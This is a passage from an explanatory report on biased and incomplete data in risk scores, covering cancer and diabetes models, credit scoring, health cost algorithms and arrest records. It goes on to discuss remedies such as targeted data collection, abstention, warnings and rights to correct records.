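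Zink and colleagues then built two risk models from age, sex, screening history, weight, smoking and similar predictors. The first left out race, and its odds ratio for family history was 1.26 for everyone. The second included race and allowed the effect of family history to differ by group, with odds ratios of 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. In the second model, Black participants with no known family history had 1.38 times the odds of White participants with no known family history.

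The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and adding race improved calibration for both. It also raised the proportion of Black participants in the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The AUC barely changed, rising from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 for White participants. Adding race can correct a group's average predicted risk without identifying the people whose family history is missing.

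Zink and colleagues conclude that unequal under-reporting is an important cause of the difference, but missing histories alone can't easily explain a ratio of 0.98. If Black participants really had a family history as often as White participants reported one (8.4%), fewer than 3% of those without a reported history would have one. If a history also raised the odds of cancer by 74% in both groups, the measured ratio would fall only from 1.74 to about 1.71. For it to fall even to 1.29, nearly half of the people without a reported history would need to have one. False "yes" answers, perhaps from people who confuse one abdominal cancer with another, would weaken the link faster. Other causes of cancer could also matter more among Black participants, though the result held after the researchers adjusted for education, income and insurance. The study's evidence that a reported history is less predictive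 for Black participants is therefore stronger than its evidence for the cause.

The answers also came from a research survey in which everyone got the same questions. A clinic's records depend on whether a doctor asked, so the gap there could be larger or smaller.

### Arguments about race in health scores

Including race in a model can improve calibration even when the other predictors are accurate. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) predicted diabetes from age and body mass index in a national health survey of about 18,000 people. Both predictors are probably about equally accurate across racial groups. The model without race still underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic people and overestimated it for White people, because risk differs by race among people of the same age and body mass index.

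A model without race predicts a 1.15% risk of diabetes for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5. About 2% of Asian patients with that prediction have diabetes, so if screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%, this patient would miss a useful test. At that threshold, leaving out race would deny a useful test to nearly 14% of Asian patients and give a needless one to about 9% of White patients.

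This makes the cancer result harder to interpret. Better calibration after adding race doesn't prove that the records were faulty, because a real difference in risk would also improve calibration.

The case against using race rests partly on its past use in medicine. Some older adjustments relied on dubious data or racist beliefs about bodies, and doctors have mistaken the effects of poverty and poor care for biology. Some adjustments may also lower Black patients' scores and so reduce their access to care. Some legal scholars argue that certain uses of race in algorithms are unlawful. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that a hospital may have good reason to leave race out, to discourage the idea that race is a biological cause of disease, but they want the hospital to count the patients who lose a useful test as a result.

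Another objection, at the level of individuals, is that the adjusted cancer model raises the predicted risk of every Black participant without a reported family history, including those who know that no parent or sibling had the disease.

Zink and colleagues limit their conclusion, because they expect race adjustment to fail where it makes a model fit its training data too closely or where the outcome measure is biased. Their outcome measure was fairly sound, since it combined follow-up surveys with cancer registries and death records. A higher score would also lead to screening, which is usually a benefit. A tool that predicts arrests and helps a judge decide whom to detain lacks a sound outcome measure, and a higher score does not usually benefit the person scored.

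### Thin credit files

Credit records pose a similar problem on a much larger scale. Someone with one credit card and no mortgage has a thin file, which contains few loans or few years of history. According to Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), a late payment from several years ago can lower that person's score disproportionately, although it may be a weak predictor of whether they will default now.

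Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much less accurate credit scores are for disadvantaged groups. They linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to property records and to a marketing dataset with personal characteristics. For rejected mortgage applicants, they used defaults on other debts, such as car loans, as a proxy for mortgage default, because the two tracked each other closely among people who did get mortgages.

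VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had an AUC 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others. This could have three causes. The model might fit these groups badly, their files might contain too little information, or their defaults might be harder to predict from any file, for example because their incomes depend more on the state of the economy.

To test the first explanation, Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group and also tried giving disadvantaged groups more weight in a shared model. They used both simple regressions and machine learning models with hundreds of variables from the credit files. The gap in accuracy hardly changed, so a badly fitting model can't be the main cause.

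Differences between the groups' credit files in the number of loans, length of history, past defaults and variety of accounts explained about half of the gap. Most of the rest was among people with no record of default. Data on payday loans, which ordinary credit files omit, didn't explain it. Defaults in the disadvantaged groups seemed harder to predict in general, which no change to credit records would fix.

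The result fits Chen and colleagues' division of error into bias, variance and noise, in which only new information reduces noise. It also suggests that lenders are unlikely to solve the problem with better software.

### From noisy scores to refused mortgages

A less accurate credit score doesn't necessarily lead to more refusals. Suppose true creditworthiness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups of applicants. The score adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group and 1.1 in the second. A lender who knows this will estimate each applicant's creditworthiness as a weighted average of the score and the group mean, giving the score a weight of 80% in the first group and 45% in the second.

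If the lender approves applicants whose estimates are at least 0.5, 29% of the first group and 23% of the second get a loan. If the cut-off is −0.5, the figures are 71% and 77%. Noise pulls estimates towards the group average, so it reduces approvals when the average is below the cut-off and increases them when it is above. At both cut-offs, the lender makes more mistakes in the second group.

Blattner and Nelson therefore needed to know the true default risk of applicants near the cut-off. They used the periodic examinations in which US regulators check whether banks serve their local communities. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, and the extra borrowers are people they would otherwise have narrowly refused. If the bank's information were worthless, these borrowers would default no more often than its average customer. The more their default rate exceeds the average, the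 better the bank's information predicts default.

From this they estimated that the noise in minority applicants' credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times that of the noise in other applicants' scores. If the scores were equally precise, the gap in mortgage approvals would shrink by up to half. Nearly half of the added approvals among minority applicants would go to creditworthy people who had been refused.

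The estimate relies on a simplified model of a lender who knows how noisy each group's scores are and correctly accounts for it. It also ignores interest rates, although a lender might charge a doubtful applicant more instead of refusing. Equal precision would also be hard to achieve. Fuller files would remove only about half of the accuracy gap, the part that comes from thin files, so they would probably close less than half of the approval gap.

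Unequal precision is also a different problem from unequal scores. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports a median credit score of 743 for White people and 604 for Black people. The gap in average scores is 97 points at age 30 and still 92 points at age 60, which suggests that short credit histories are not the main cause, since files grow longer with age.

That study also found larger gaps than earlier studies that inferred race from postcodes. Wrong race labels make groups look more alike, so any such errors in the marketing data that Blattner and Nelson used may have led them to understate the gap in accuracy.

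### Adults without a usable credit record

*Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) reports that the standard estimate of how many Americans had no credit record was about twice the true number. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, had put the number at 26 million, or 11% of adults, and that figure remained standard for ten years.

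| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record too old to score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Too little information to score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Scored | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The bureau counts people without credit records by subtracting the number of credit files from the number of adults in the census. Its first sample left out files that held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the bureau wrongly counted people with such files as having none.

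The correction changes the explanation for missing credit scores more than the number of adults without one. About 32 million adults had no score in 2020. Only 7 million of them had no credit file, while the other 25 million had files that were too old or too thin to score. Creating new files would not help this larger group, who need recent activity on the files they already have.

The corrected figures don't include a breakdown by race. In the original estimate, about 15% of Black and Hispanic consumers had no credit record, compared with 9% of White consumers, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB: 25-Million-Plus Americans Deemed "Credit Invisible"*. Another 13% of Black, 12% of Hispanic and 7% of White consumers had a file without a score. CFPB (2015) reported that these gaps appear early in adult life and persist. The direction of the gaps is probably still right, but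 their sizes are unreliable because the people the bureau had missed may not be spread evenly across groups.

### Medical spending as a measure of illness

In credit, the outcome measure is default, which is fairly close to what lenders care about because it costs them money. Choosing a measure is harder for hospitals looking for patients who need extra care, because no single entry in a patient's records shows how ill they are.

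*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that assigns patients to a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The tool predicts how much each patient will cost in the next year. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualify automatically, and others above the 55th percentile are referred to their doctor for consideration. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital and included their scores and their later bills, diagnoses and test results.

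The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse-controlled diabetes than White patients with the same score.

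The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare keep poorer patients from seeing a doctor, and that Black patients may trust the health system less or get different treatment from it.

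The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It reached this number by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It measured illness by the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance.

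In another experiment, which is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve, they trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of risk scores when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Doctors had corrected the disparity much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

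The manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer and the researchers combined predictions of cost and health, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports an 84% reduction.

The number of diagnosed chronic conditions is also an imperfect outcome measure, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9, so their files may omit more conditions. If so, the real difference in health was larger than the study measured, and a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate some Black patients' needs.

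Hospitals may be able to spot a bad outcome measure before they build a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a statistic called AEq for comparing groups within a dataset. Among high-risk patients, AEq differed clearly between Black and White patients when the outcome was cost, but not when the outcome was chronic conditions. AEq also differed by race among lower-risk patients, so a hospital would have to check it at the risk level where the hospital makes decisions.

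### Arrest as a measure of offending

Courts have no direct measure of offending comparable to a blood test, so Corbett-Davies and Goel favour arrests for violence as the outcome measure, since police have less discretion over violent crime than over drugs. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this advice using police reports of 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as either Black or White. The table shows how often police made an arrest.

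| Offence | Incidents | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |

Black offenders were less likely than White offenders to be arrested for assault and robbery, the opposite of the gap in drug arrests. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults. In Nashville, where 57% were Black, they made an arrest in 54%. Within each city, arrest rates for Black and White offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White one, which produced most of the state's 20-point gap.

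Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places like Memphis. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them, and the data can't distinguish between the two. Some of the variation in arrest rates may also come from differences in reporting, since a police force that fails to report incidents without an arrest will appear to solve nearly every crime.

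The researchers also adjusted for details such as the weapon, the injury, and the relationship between victim and offender. For assaults, the remaining association with the offender's race was tiny, and its direction depended on the victim's race and the kind of area, so no single correction factor for race would work everywhere.

These figures cover only crimes that police knew about, and in 2019 victims reported about two in five violent crimes. Black victims also seem more likely to report, which could offset some of the gap in arrests. Earlier studies found that the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims describe in surveys. Even if the two match nationally, arrest rates can still differ by a factor of two between cities in the same state.

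### Checking a score against the wrong outcome

A developer normally tests a model by comparing its predictions with what happened later. If the outcome measure is faulty, the test has the same fault as the training data. The arrest rates in Tennessee show how such a test can mislead.

Suppose courts release 1,000 people in Memphis and 1,000 in Nashville, and in each city 400 of them commit one further assault that police learn about. At the cities' actual arrest rates, police arrest 104 people in Memphis and 216 in Nashville. A model that can't distinguish these 2,000 people gives each a 16% risk of arrest. That estimate looks too high for Memphis and too low for Nashville when compared with the arrest records.

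Adding the city as a predictor makes the model better at predicting arrests but not reoffending. The scores become 10% in Memphis and 22% in Nashville, they are perfectly calibrated to the arrest data, and the AUC for arrests rises from 0.50 to 0.60. People in the two cities reoffend equally often, so the improvement comes entirely from predicting what the police do. The new model's AUC for actual offending is still 0.50.

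Published accuracy figures for criminal risk tools could include some of this false accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Few such studies report calibration, and many barely examine how the recorded outcomes came about. The problem is worse because the usual predictors include earlier arrests, which reflect the same police habits as the later ones.

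In the hospital data, too, a manager who judged the two models by spending would choose the cost model over the one that predicted chronic conditions, even though the cost model passed over more of the sick Black patients. The 3% of patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the other model's top 3%.

### When dropping a predictor helps

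Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that including a useless predictor can do harm when the outcome measure is biased. Their main example is neighbourhood. Developers often include every predictor they have because they assume that useless ones do no harm.

Suppose 1,000 people live in a heavily policed area and 1,000 in a lightly policed one. In each area, half are frequent offenders with a 60% chance of offending again, and the other half have a 20% chance. In the heavily policed area, 80% of the frequent offenders and 40% of the others had been arrested before, compared with 40% and 10% in the lightly policed area. Police later arrest 60% of reoffenders in the heavily policed area and 30% in the lightly policed one.

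| | People | Reoffend | Arrested again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed, earlier arrest | 600 | 280 (47%) | 168 (28%) |
| Lightly policed, earlier arrest | 250 | 130 (52%) | 39 (16%) |
| Heavily policed, no earlier arrest | 400 | 120 (30%) | 72 (18%) |
| Lightly policed, no earlier arrest | 750 | 270 (36%) | 81 (11%) |

Among people with an earlier arrest, those in the lightly policed area are more likely to reoffend, because it takes more offending to get arrested there. But they are less likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the area to predict arrests therefore gives people with no earlier arrest in the heavily policed area a higher risk of arrest (18%) than people with an earlier arrest in the lightly policed area (16%).

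If a court can supervise 850 people, a model that uses only earlier arrests selects the 850 who have one, and 410 of them reoffend. A model that also uses area selects the 600 people in the heavily policed area who have an earlier arrest and 250 who do not, and about 355 of these 850 reoffend. However, 213 of the people selected by the second model are later arrested, compared with 207 of those selected by the first, so a developer who checked the models against arrests would keep area in the model.

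Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the recorded one, *Z* the predictor in question and *X* the other predictors. Suppose the full model's prediction changes linearly with *Z*. A model trained on *Y*′ will then predict *Y* with a smaller average squared error without *Z* if, among people with the same *X*, *Z* is on average positively related to *Y*′ but negatively related to *Y*, or the reverse. The same is true if *Z* affects the prediction but has no average relation to *Y* among these people. If *Y*′ differs from *Y* only by random noise unrelated to the predictors, the usual advice to include more information generally holds.

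A developer can measure how *Z* relates to the recorded outcome but can rarely measure how it relates to the true one. For 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, the researchers had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later offending. Leaving out the area gave a higher AUC for offending when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests. Including it was better when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The data couldn't show which assumption was right, so a developer has to defend one with outside evidence about how the police operate.

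The health care test used synthetic hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. The data include both costs and illness, so models that predicted cost could be checked against patients' later illness. One model used 150 predictors, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending, age, sex and race. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

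Race therefore improved the model that predicted cancer, but the smaller model of medical cost did better without race and the other omitted predictors, because the two models predicted different outcomes. Black participants who reported no family history had more cancer than White participants who also reported none, so adding race moved the Black participants' scores closer to their true risk. Black patients had lower medical costs than equally sick White patients, so adding race to a cost model can move Black patients' scores further from their true risk.

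## Remedies: better records, second assessments and rules

Adding predictors, dropping them and imputing missing values all change how a model uses the records an agency already has, but none of them can recover a psychiatric admission that never reached the database. Someone has to ask the applicant or get the record from elsewhere, and until then staff need another way to decide. These remedies require money or staff time, or reduce privacy, and each corrects only some of the faults.

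### Uncertainty and group averages

The hypothetical groups A and B had equal risk but unequal records. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Lazar Reich, 2021) shows that error rates can also differ when records are equally informative but the groups have different average outcomes.

Suppose a lender estimates creditworthiness from financial data without knowing anyone's group. For people whose true creditworthiness is *a*, in a group whose average is μ, the estimate averages

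(1 − γ)μ + γ*a*

where γ is the share of the variation in creditworthiness that the data explain. The less the data explain, the more the estimates bunch around the group's average. A reliable borrower from a group with a low average therefore tends to get a lower estimate than an equally reliable borrower from another group. This happens even though the lender doesn't know the group, because income and debt already reflect the difference between the groups.

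The table is calculated from Lazar Reich's illustrative values. Creditworthiness averages 0 in one group and −1 in the other, with a variance of 2 in both. Everyone above 0 would repay. The data explain half of the variation in creditworthiness in the first two rows and 80% in the last. The strict lender approves applicants whose estimated creditworthiness is above 1, and the lenient lender approves those above −1.

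| Share of reliable borrowers who get a loan | Strict lender | Lenient lender |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-average group | 29% | 97% |
| Lower-average group | 9% | 88% |
| Lower-average group, better data | 23% | 98% |

Defaulters in the lower-average group are also less likely to get a loan than defaulters in the other group. If a high score leads to an investigation instead of a loan, the group with the higher average risk gets more needless investigations, and the other group has more missed cases.

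Lazar Reich proves that a lender can give reliable borrowers in the lower-average group an equal chance of approval in only two ways. It can approve more people from that group than their share of reliable borrowers, usually by lowering their cut-off, or it can make more accurate decisions about that group than about the other. Lazar Reich calls the second approach "affirmative information", in contrast to affirmative action.

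### A test of affirmative information

Lazar Reich compared the two approaches with data from a US Census Bureau survey. The models used people's answers from two years earlier to predict who would report paying their rent, mortgage and utility bills in 2016. About 93% of people educated beyond high school paid, compared with 89% of the others. The first model used only assets, debt and income. For the affirmative information test, a second model scored the less educated group using many more of their answers, including some about food, family structure and use of social programmes.

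At every cut-off, affirmative information led to a higher share of repaid loans than affirmative action. It initially raised approvals of reliable borrowers in the less educated group by less. Once the simulated lender could choose new cut-offs to maximise its profit, affirmative action led it to approve fewer reliable borrowers in the better educated group and only slightly more in the less educated group. Affirmative information barely changed approvals in the better educated group, and the less educated group did better than under affirmative action unless defaults cost the lender very little.

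This is encouraging, but no real lender took part, and the study used payment of household bills as a substitute for loan repayment. The first model was also easy to improve on, because its average squared error for the less educated group was 0.098, about the same as if it had given everyone in the group an 89% chance of paying. The extra answers reduced the error only to 0.092. Lazar Reich acknowledges that collecting data costs money and that it may help less when the cut-off is far below the average, because more accurate scores then move some people below it.

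### Choosing whom to ask

An agency can reduce the cost by collecting extra information only where it might change a decision. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lender with $2,000, enough for five $400 loans, and 13 applicants. Five applicants have good credit histories, and lending to each has an expected social value of $750. The other eight have no credit history, and lending to each has an expected value of $500. Spending $50 to check one of these eight would show whether the loan is worth $1,000 or nothing.

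Without checks, the lender lends to the five people with good histories, for a total value of $3,750. If it checks the other eight, it spends $400 and can expect to find four good borrowers, whose loans have a total value of $4,000. Checking is the better plan, but it would stop being worthwhile if each check cost more than about $67. It also results in one fewer loan, and none to the people with good histories.

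For larger problems, the lender first sets a cut-off for the value of a loan. The expected value of a plan is then the sum over all applicants of

*p* × *q* × *e* + (1 − *p*) × *o* × μ

where *p* is the chance that the lender checks the applicant, *q* the chance that the result passes the cut-off, and *e* the average value of the loan if it does. Without a check, the expected value is μ, and *o* is 1 if the applicant would get a loan anyway and 0 if not. Software finds the best set of checks that the budget allows, then repeats the calculation with other cut-offs. The lender has to know in advance what checks tend to reveal, which it can learn by checking a small random sample.

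Cai and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. They assumed that a check cost $100, a repaid loan was worth $1,000 to society and a default cost $200. When at least $50,000 of the value to society had to come from loans to people who didn't own their homes, checks raised the total value from $102,000 to $119,000. But the gain depends on the set-up. Before a check, the simulated lender knew nothing about non-owners except that 60% were creditworthy. The checks then revealed estimates from a model fitted to the same borrowers, so they were probably more informative than real checks.

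The housing agency with 760 places for groups A and B could use the same approach. After placing everyone with a recorded history, it has 200 places left. An interview would uncover a missing history for one in four people in B without an entry, but only one in 16 in A. Interviewing all 800 people in B without an entry would find 200 with a history. Giving them the remaining places would reach 100 people who would have the outcome, compared with 40 if the places were filled at random from the same 800. If each interview took 45 minutes, the upper limit for Allegheny's old survey, the interviews would take 600 hours, or ten hours for each additional person reached. This estimate assumes that everyone answers accurately. The approach also leaves out the 40 people in A whose histories are missing, since nobody interviews them.

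An agency can also buy more training records, which reduces variance but does not fill gaps in anyone's file. *Slice Tuner* (2020) shows that giving priority to the smallest group can widen the gap in error between groups. This happens when the model already predicts that group better than the others and improves quickly with more data on it, although the overall error still falls. An agency should therefore measure how fast each group's error falls with more data before buying records.

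*Trading-off price for data quality to achieve fair online allocation* (2023) models an organisation that can pay to learn someone's group before deciding whether to select them. As the price rises, the organisation buys less of this information and selects less fairly.

### The surveillance objection

Collecting more information about disadvantaged people also means watching them more closely. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, make this objection to collecting data on race, gender and sexuality for fairness checks, noting that institutions have often subjected the most disadvantaged communities to invasive data collection in the name of better services. Much of their objection also applies to service records.

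Officials can also reuse data for a purpose other than the original one. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a tool that used prisoners' data to assess their risk of reoffending and guide them to suitable programmes. In March 2020, officials told the Bureau of Prisons to use it to help decide who could move to home confinement during the pandemic.

Surveillance can make records worse. After Grindr users learned that the dating app had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer disclosed it. If homeless people stop telling shelter workers about an addiction, the data are missing not at random, and the agency can't correct for the gap from its own files.

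People usually reply that consent and limits on use can contain these risks. Andrus and Villeneuve say that people should know what their data are for and who will see the data, and that organisations should later ask whether those people still consent. But they note that people often accept terms they dislike because they need the service. Someone who needs a bed that night is in an especially weak position to refuse.

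They therefore favour collective control. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together how others may use them, while in a data trust an independent trustee manages the pool. But if members are paid, poorer people may give up more privacy. Members' data can also reveal things about people who never joined, as when US immigration authorities bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Companies may have little reason to work with a trust unless the law makes them.

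Encryption can help with audits because it lets software calculate error rates by group without revealing anyone's race to the agency. It is less useful for filling gaps in a file, since the agency must link the new fact to a person to score them.

The objection is strongest when the same fact can help someone in one office and harm them in another. A man might report a psychiatric hospitalization to get housing, and it could later raise his child's screening score if the county let the screening model use it. Storing interview answers where the screening model can't access them would protect him better than a consent form. The case for collection is stronger when someone volunteers a fact for a single decision and the fact can only help them, such as when a renter shows a lender their record of paying rent.

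Sharing existing records can spare people repeated questions, but it carries similar risks. Dwyer (2024) notes in *Fostering Responsible Tech Use* that doctors often don't know a patient is in foster care, so they don't ask the child welfare agency for medical history. Caseworkers also spend only 20% to 35% of their time in contact with clients and others involved in a case, and the rest on data entry and clerical work. Automatic links between agencies could ease both problems. But a teacher who learns that a pupil is in foster care may expect less of the child or mention a court case in front of classmates, so access should be limited to people who need it.

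### Declining to score

An agency can also withhold a score it doesn't trust and leave the decision to staff, which researchers call abstention. This seems well suited to thin files, but most methods decide when to abstain by how uncertain the prediction is, not by how little information the file contains.

A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a predicted risk *p*, it is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

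Entropy is 1 when the predicted risk is 50% and falls to 0 as the risk approaches 0% or 100%. Suppose the agency scoring groups A and B withholds every score with an entropy of at least 0.9, which covers predicted risks from about 32% to 68%, and sends those cases to staff. Staff then receive all 560 people with a recorded history, whose predicted risk is 50%. The 1,440 people without an entry have a predicted risk of 16.7% and an entropy of 0.65, so they all keep their low scores. They include the 240 people whose histories are missing, who are the ones staff should assess.

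Abstention can also widen the gap in error rates between groups, as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. In the first, the model has high confidence scores for 800 people and misclassifies 5% of them, along with 40% of the other 200. In the second, it has high confidence scores for 600 people and misclassifies 25% of them, along with 30% of the other 400. If the model assesses everyone, the error rates are 12% and 27%. If it assesses only the high-confidence cases, the rates fall to 5% and 25%, but the gap grows from 15 to 20 points, and twice as many people go without an assessment in the second group as in the first.

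*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a method that adjusts an existing model to meet chosen limits on abstention and on disparities between groups. The method needs enough data on applicants but doesn't need their outcomes. In the paper's tests, moderate abstention let the model meet the fairness limit without the usual loss of accuracy. Accuracy was measured only on the people the model scored, so an agency still needs to know how well its staff decide the remaining cases.

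*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that models that abstain when their confidence is low do so disproportionately for small subgroups, and that most researchers check fairness only for broad groups. Instead of abstaining, it proposes using evidence from the larger groups to which a small subgroup belongs. People in the subgroup then get a prediction, but it may be wrong if the subgroup differs from the larger groups in ways the data don't show.

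### A warning instead of a blank

Staff could also see uncertain scores with a warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with abstention under UK law, using hypothetical tools for consumer credit and reoffending. Under abstention, staff decide some cases without a score and others with one. If thin credit files are more common in one ethnic group, its members will more often wait longer and depend on the judgement of individual loan officers.

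A neutral rule with this effect could be unlawful indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 unless the lender can justify it as proportionate. Sargeant and colleagues think a warning is easier to justify because it doesn't withhold information, though it can still affect groups unequally.

Their argument is about law, and they say it is uncertain whether warnings improve decisions. People often follow a model's advice when it is wrong, and many find uncertainty hard to interpret. A general warning gives staff little to act on. AFST screeners caught many wrongly low scores, but they had other information to check. Staff might get more use from a warning that the county has no medical claims for an applicant since March, because they would know what to ask about.

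### Testing a fallback assessment

A fallback assessment gives staff new information, so it can make up for missing records and missing entries. Most of the evidence on how these assessments work in practice comes from Allegheny's housing tool, whose problems suggest several tests for other agencies.

An agency should check that its data-quality flag measures how complete a person's records are, which the age of a client ID does not. A better flag would count the months in which the database could have recorded an event, such as those when the person lived in the county and had Medicaid. Staff can learn something about a person from 24 such months without an admission, but very little from two.

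The two scores should also represent the same risk, but Allegheny's did so only loosely in the 2020 tests. To compare the scores properly, an agency has to follow the people who take the fallback assessment, since they may differ from the people in its training data.

If the second score can raise someone's priority but never lower it, chance errors in it can only help the people who take the assessment. An agency could avoid this by fitting a model that predicts the outcome from both scores. The one-way rule may still be justified, because people may refuse a second assessment or answer less honestly if it could count against them. But an agency that keeps the rule should offer the second assessment to everyone with a thin file, not only to people whose file is new.

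Finally, the agency should publish, for each group, how many people are flagged, take the fallback, receive help, and later have the outcome without having received help. It may have to combine several years of data to make the groups large enough. In Allegheny, the fallback group was so small that its estimated 15-point enrolment gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 24 points, before adjusting for other differences.

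Giving the fallback to a random sample of people with ordinary files would help with several of these tests. It would also provide an estimate of the recording rate, the share of histories that appear in the files, which Akpinar and colleagues' correction requires. If the agency interviewed 300 people from group B, about 120 would report a history, and about 60 of those histories would be on file. The estimated recording rate would be 50%, give or take 9 points. The agency should treat the interviews as a second imperfect source because people may hide or forget things, as Allegheny found when it asked about jail in its old survey.

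### Rights to see and dispute entries

False entries are easier for people to correct than missing ones, if they can see their files. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see and dispute what credit bureaus and background check companies hold on them. The company usually has 30 days to investigate and must delete entries it can't verify. The Act generally doesn't cover a county's own database.

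The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers public agencies as well as companies. It gives people the right, with some exceptions, to get a copy of their data and have errors corrected. They can also have incomplete data completed, which in principle includes adding a missing hospital stay. But they have to notice that the stay is missing, and they are unlikely to look unless they know that hospital stays affect a score.

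Disputes can work when people get help. In a 2013 report on 1,001 consumers, the US Federal Trade Commission found that about one in five had an error that a credit bureau changed after a dispute. About one in twenty had errors serious enough to make a loan or insurance more expensive. The researchers went through the participants' credit reports with them, and most people don't get that help.

People rarely use some of these rights. Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, found that only 6.5% of eligible people in Michigan had their convictions cleared within five years of becoming eligible. Eligible people had to apply to a court, and many may not have known they could or have found the process too difficult.

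Disadvantaged groups don't always use their rights less. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* (2021) that people in majority-Black areas were more than twice as likely as people in majority-white areas to have a dispute on their credit report, for nearly every type of credit. People in majority-Black areas may face more errors, or credit repair companies may be more active in those areas. The figures don't show whose disputes succeed.

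Unequal use of a correction process can create a gap in error rates between groups that started with the same rate. Suppose 20% of files in each of two groups contain a false entry. If 40% of the affected people in one group and 10% in the other get the entry corrected, the shares of files with a false entry fall to 12% and 18%. An agency that relies on people to correct their own files should therefore record who asks for a correction and who gets one.

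### Sealing and expiry dates

Automatic sealing removes the need to apply. Pennsylvania passed the first US law of this kind in 2018, covering arrests that didn't lead to conviction and some old minor convictions. Courts and police have to link their records to find eligible cases, so a misspelt name can leave someone's case unsealed. Private companies may also keep old copies of records, as Lageson and Stewart found in New Jersey.

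An agency can deal with some stale entries without a new law by giving its predictors expiry dates. The Fair Credit Reporting Act similarly requires credit reports to omit most negative entries after seven years. The main drawback is that a risk model may lose accuracy. Removing the "ever" predictors from the AFST reduced its accuracy very little, but it also closed little of the racial gap.

Gradual expiry would keep more information than a fixed limit. If an entry lost half its weight every three years, a jail booking from last month would count almost fully and one from 20 years ago would keep about 1% of its weight. The agency would need the date of each event, but some databases may hold only a yes/no flag.

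Removing old entries from records can help a parent reported for neglect, but it can also make a homeless applicant lose priority or leave someone with too little history for a credit score. Agencies should therefore choose expiry dates separately for each tool and test who gains and who loses.

### Legal duties on data quality

Individual rights rely largely on people to get errors in their own records corrected. Some laws instead place duties on the organisations that build or use a model, but few clearly require them to compare errors between groups.

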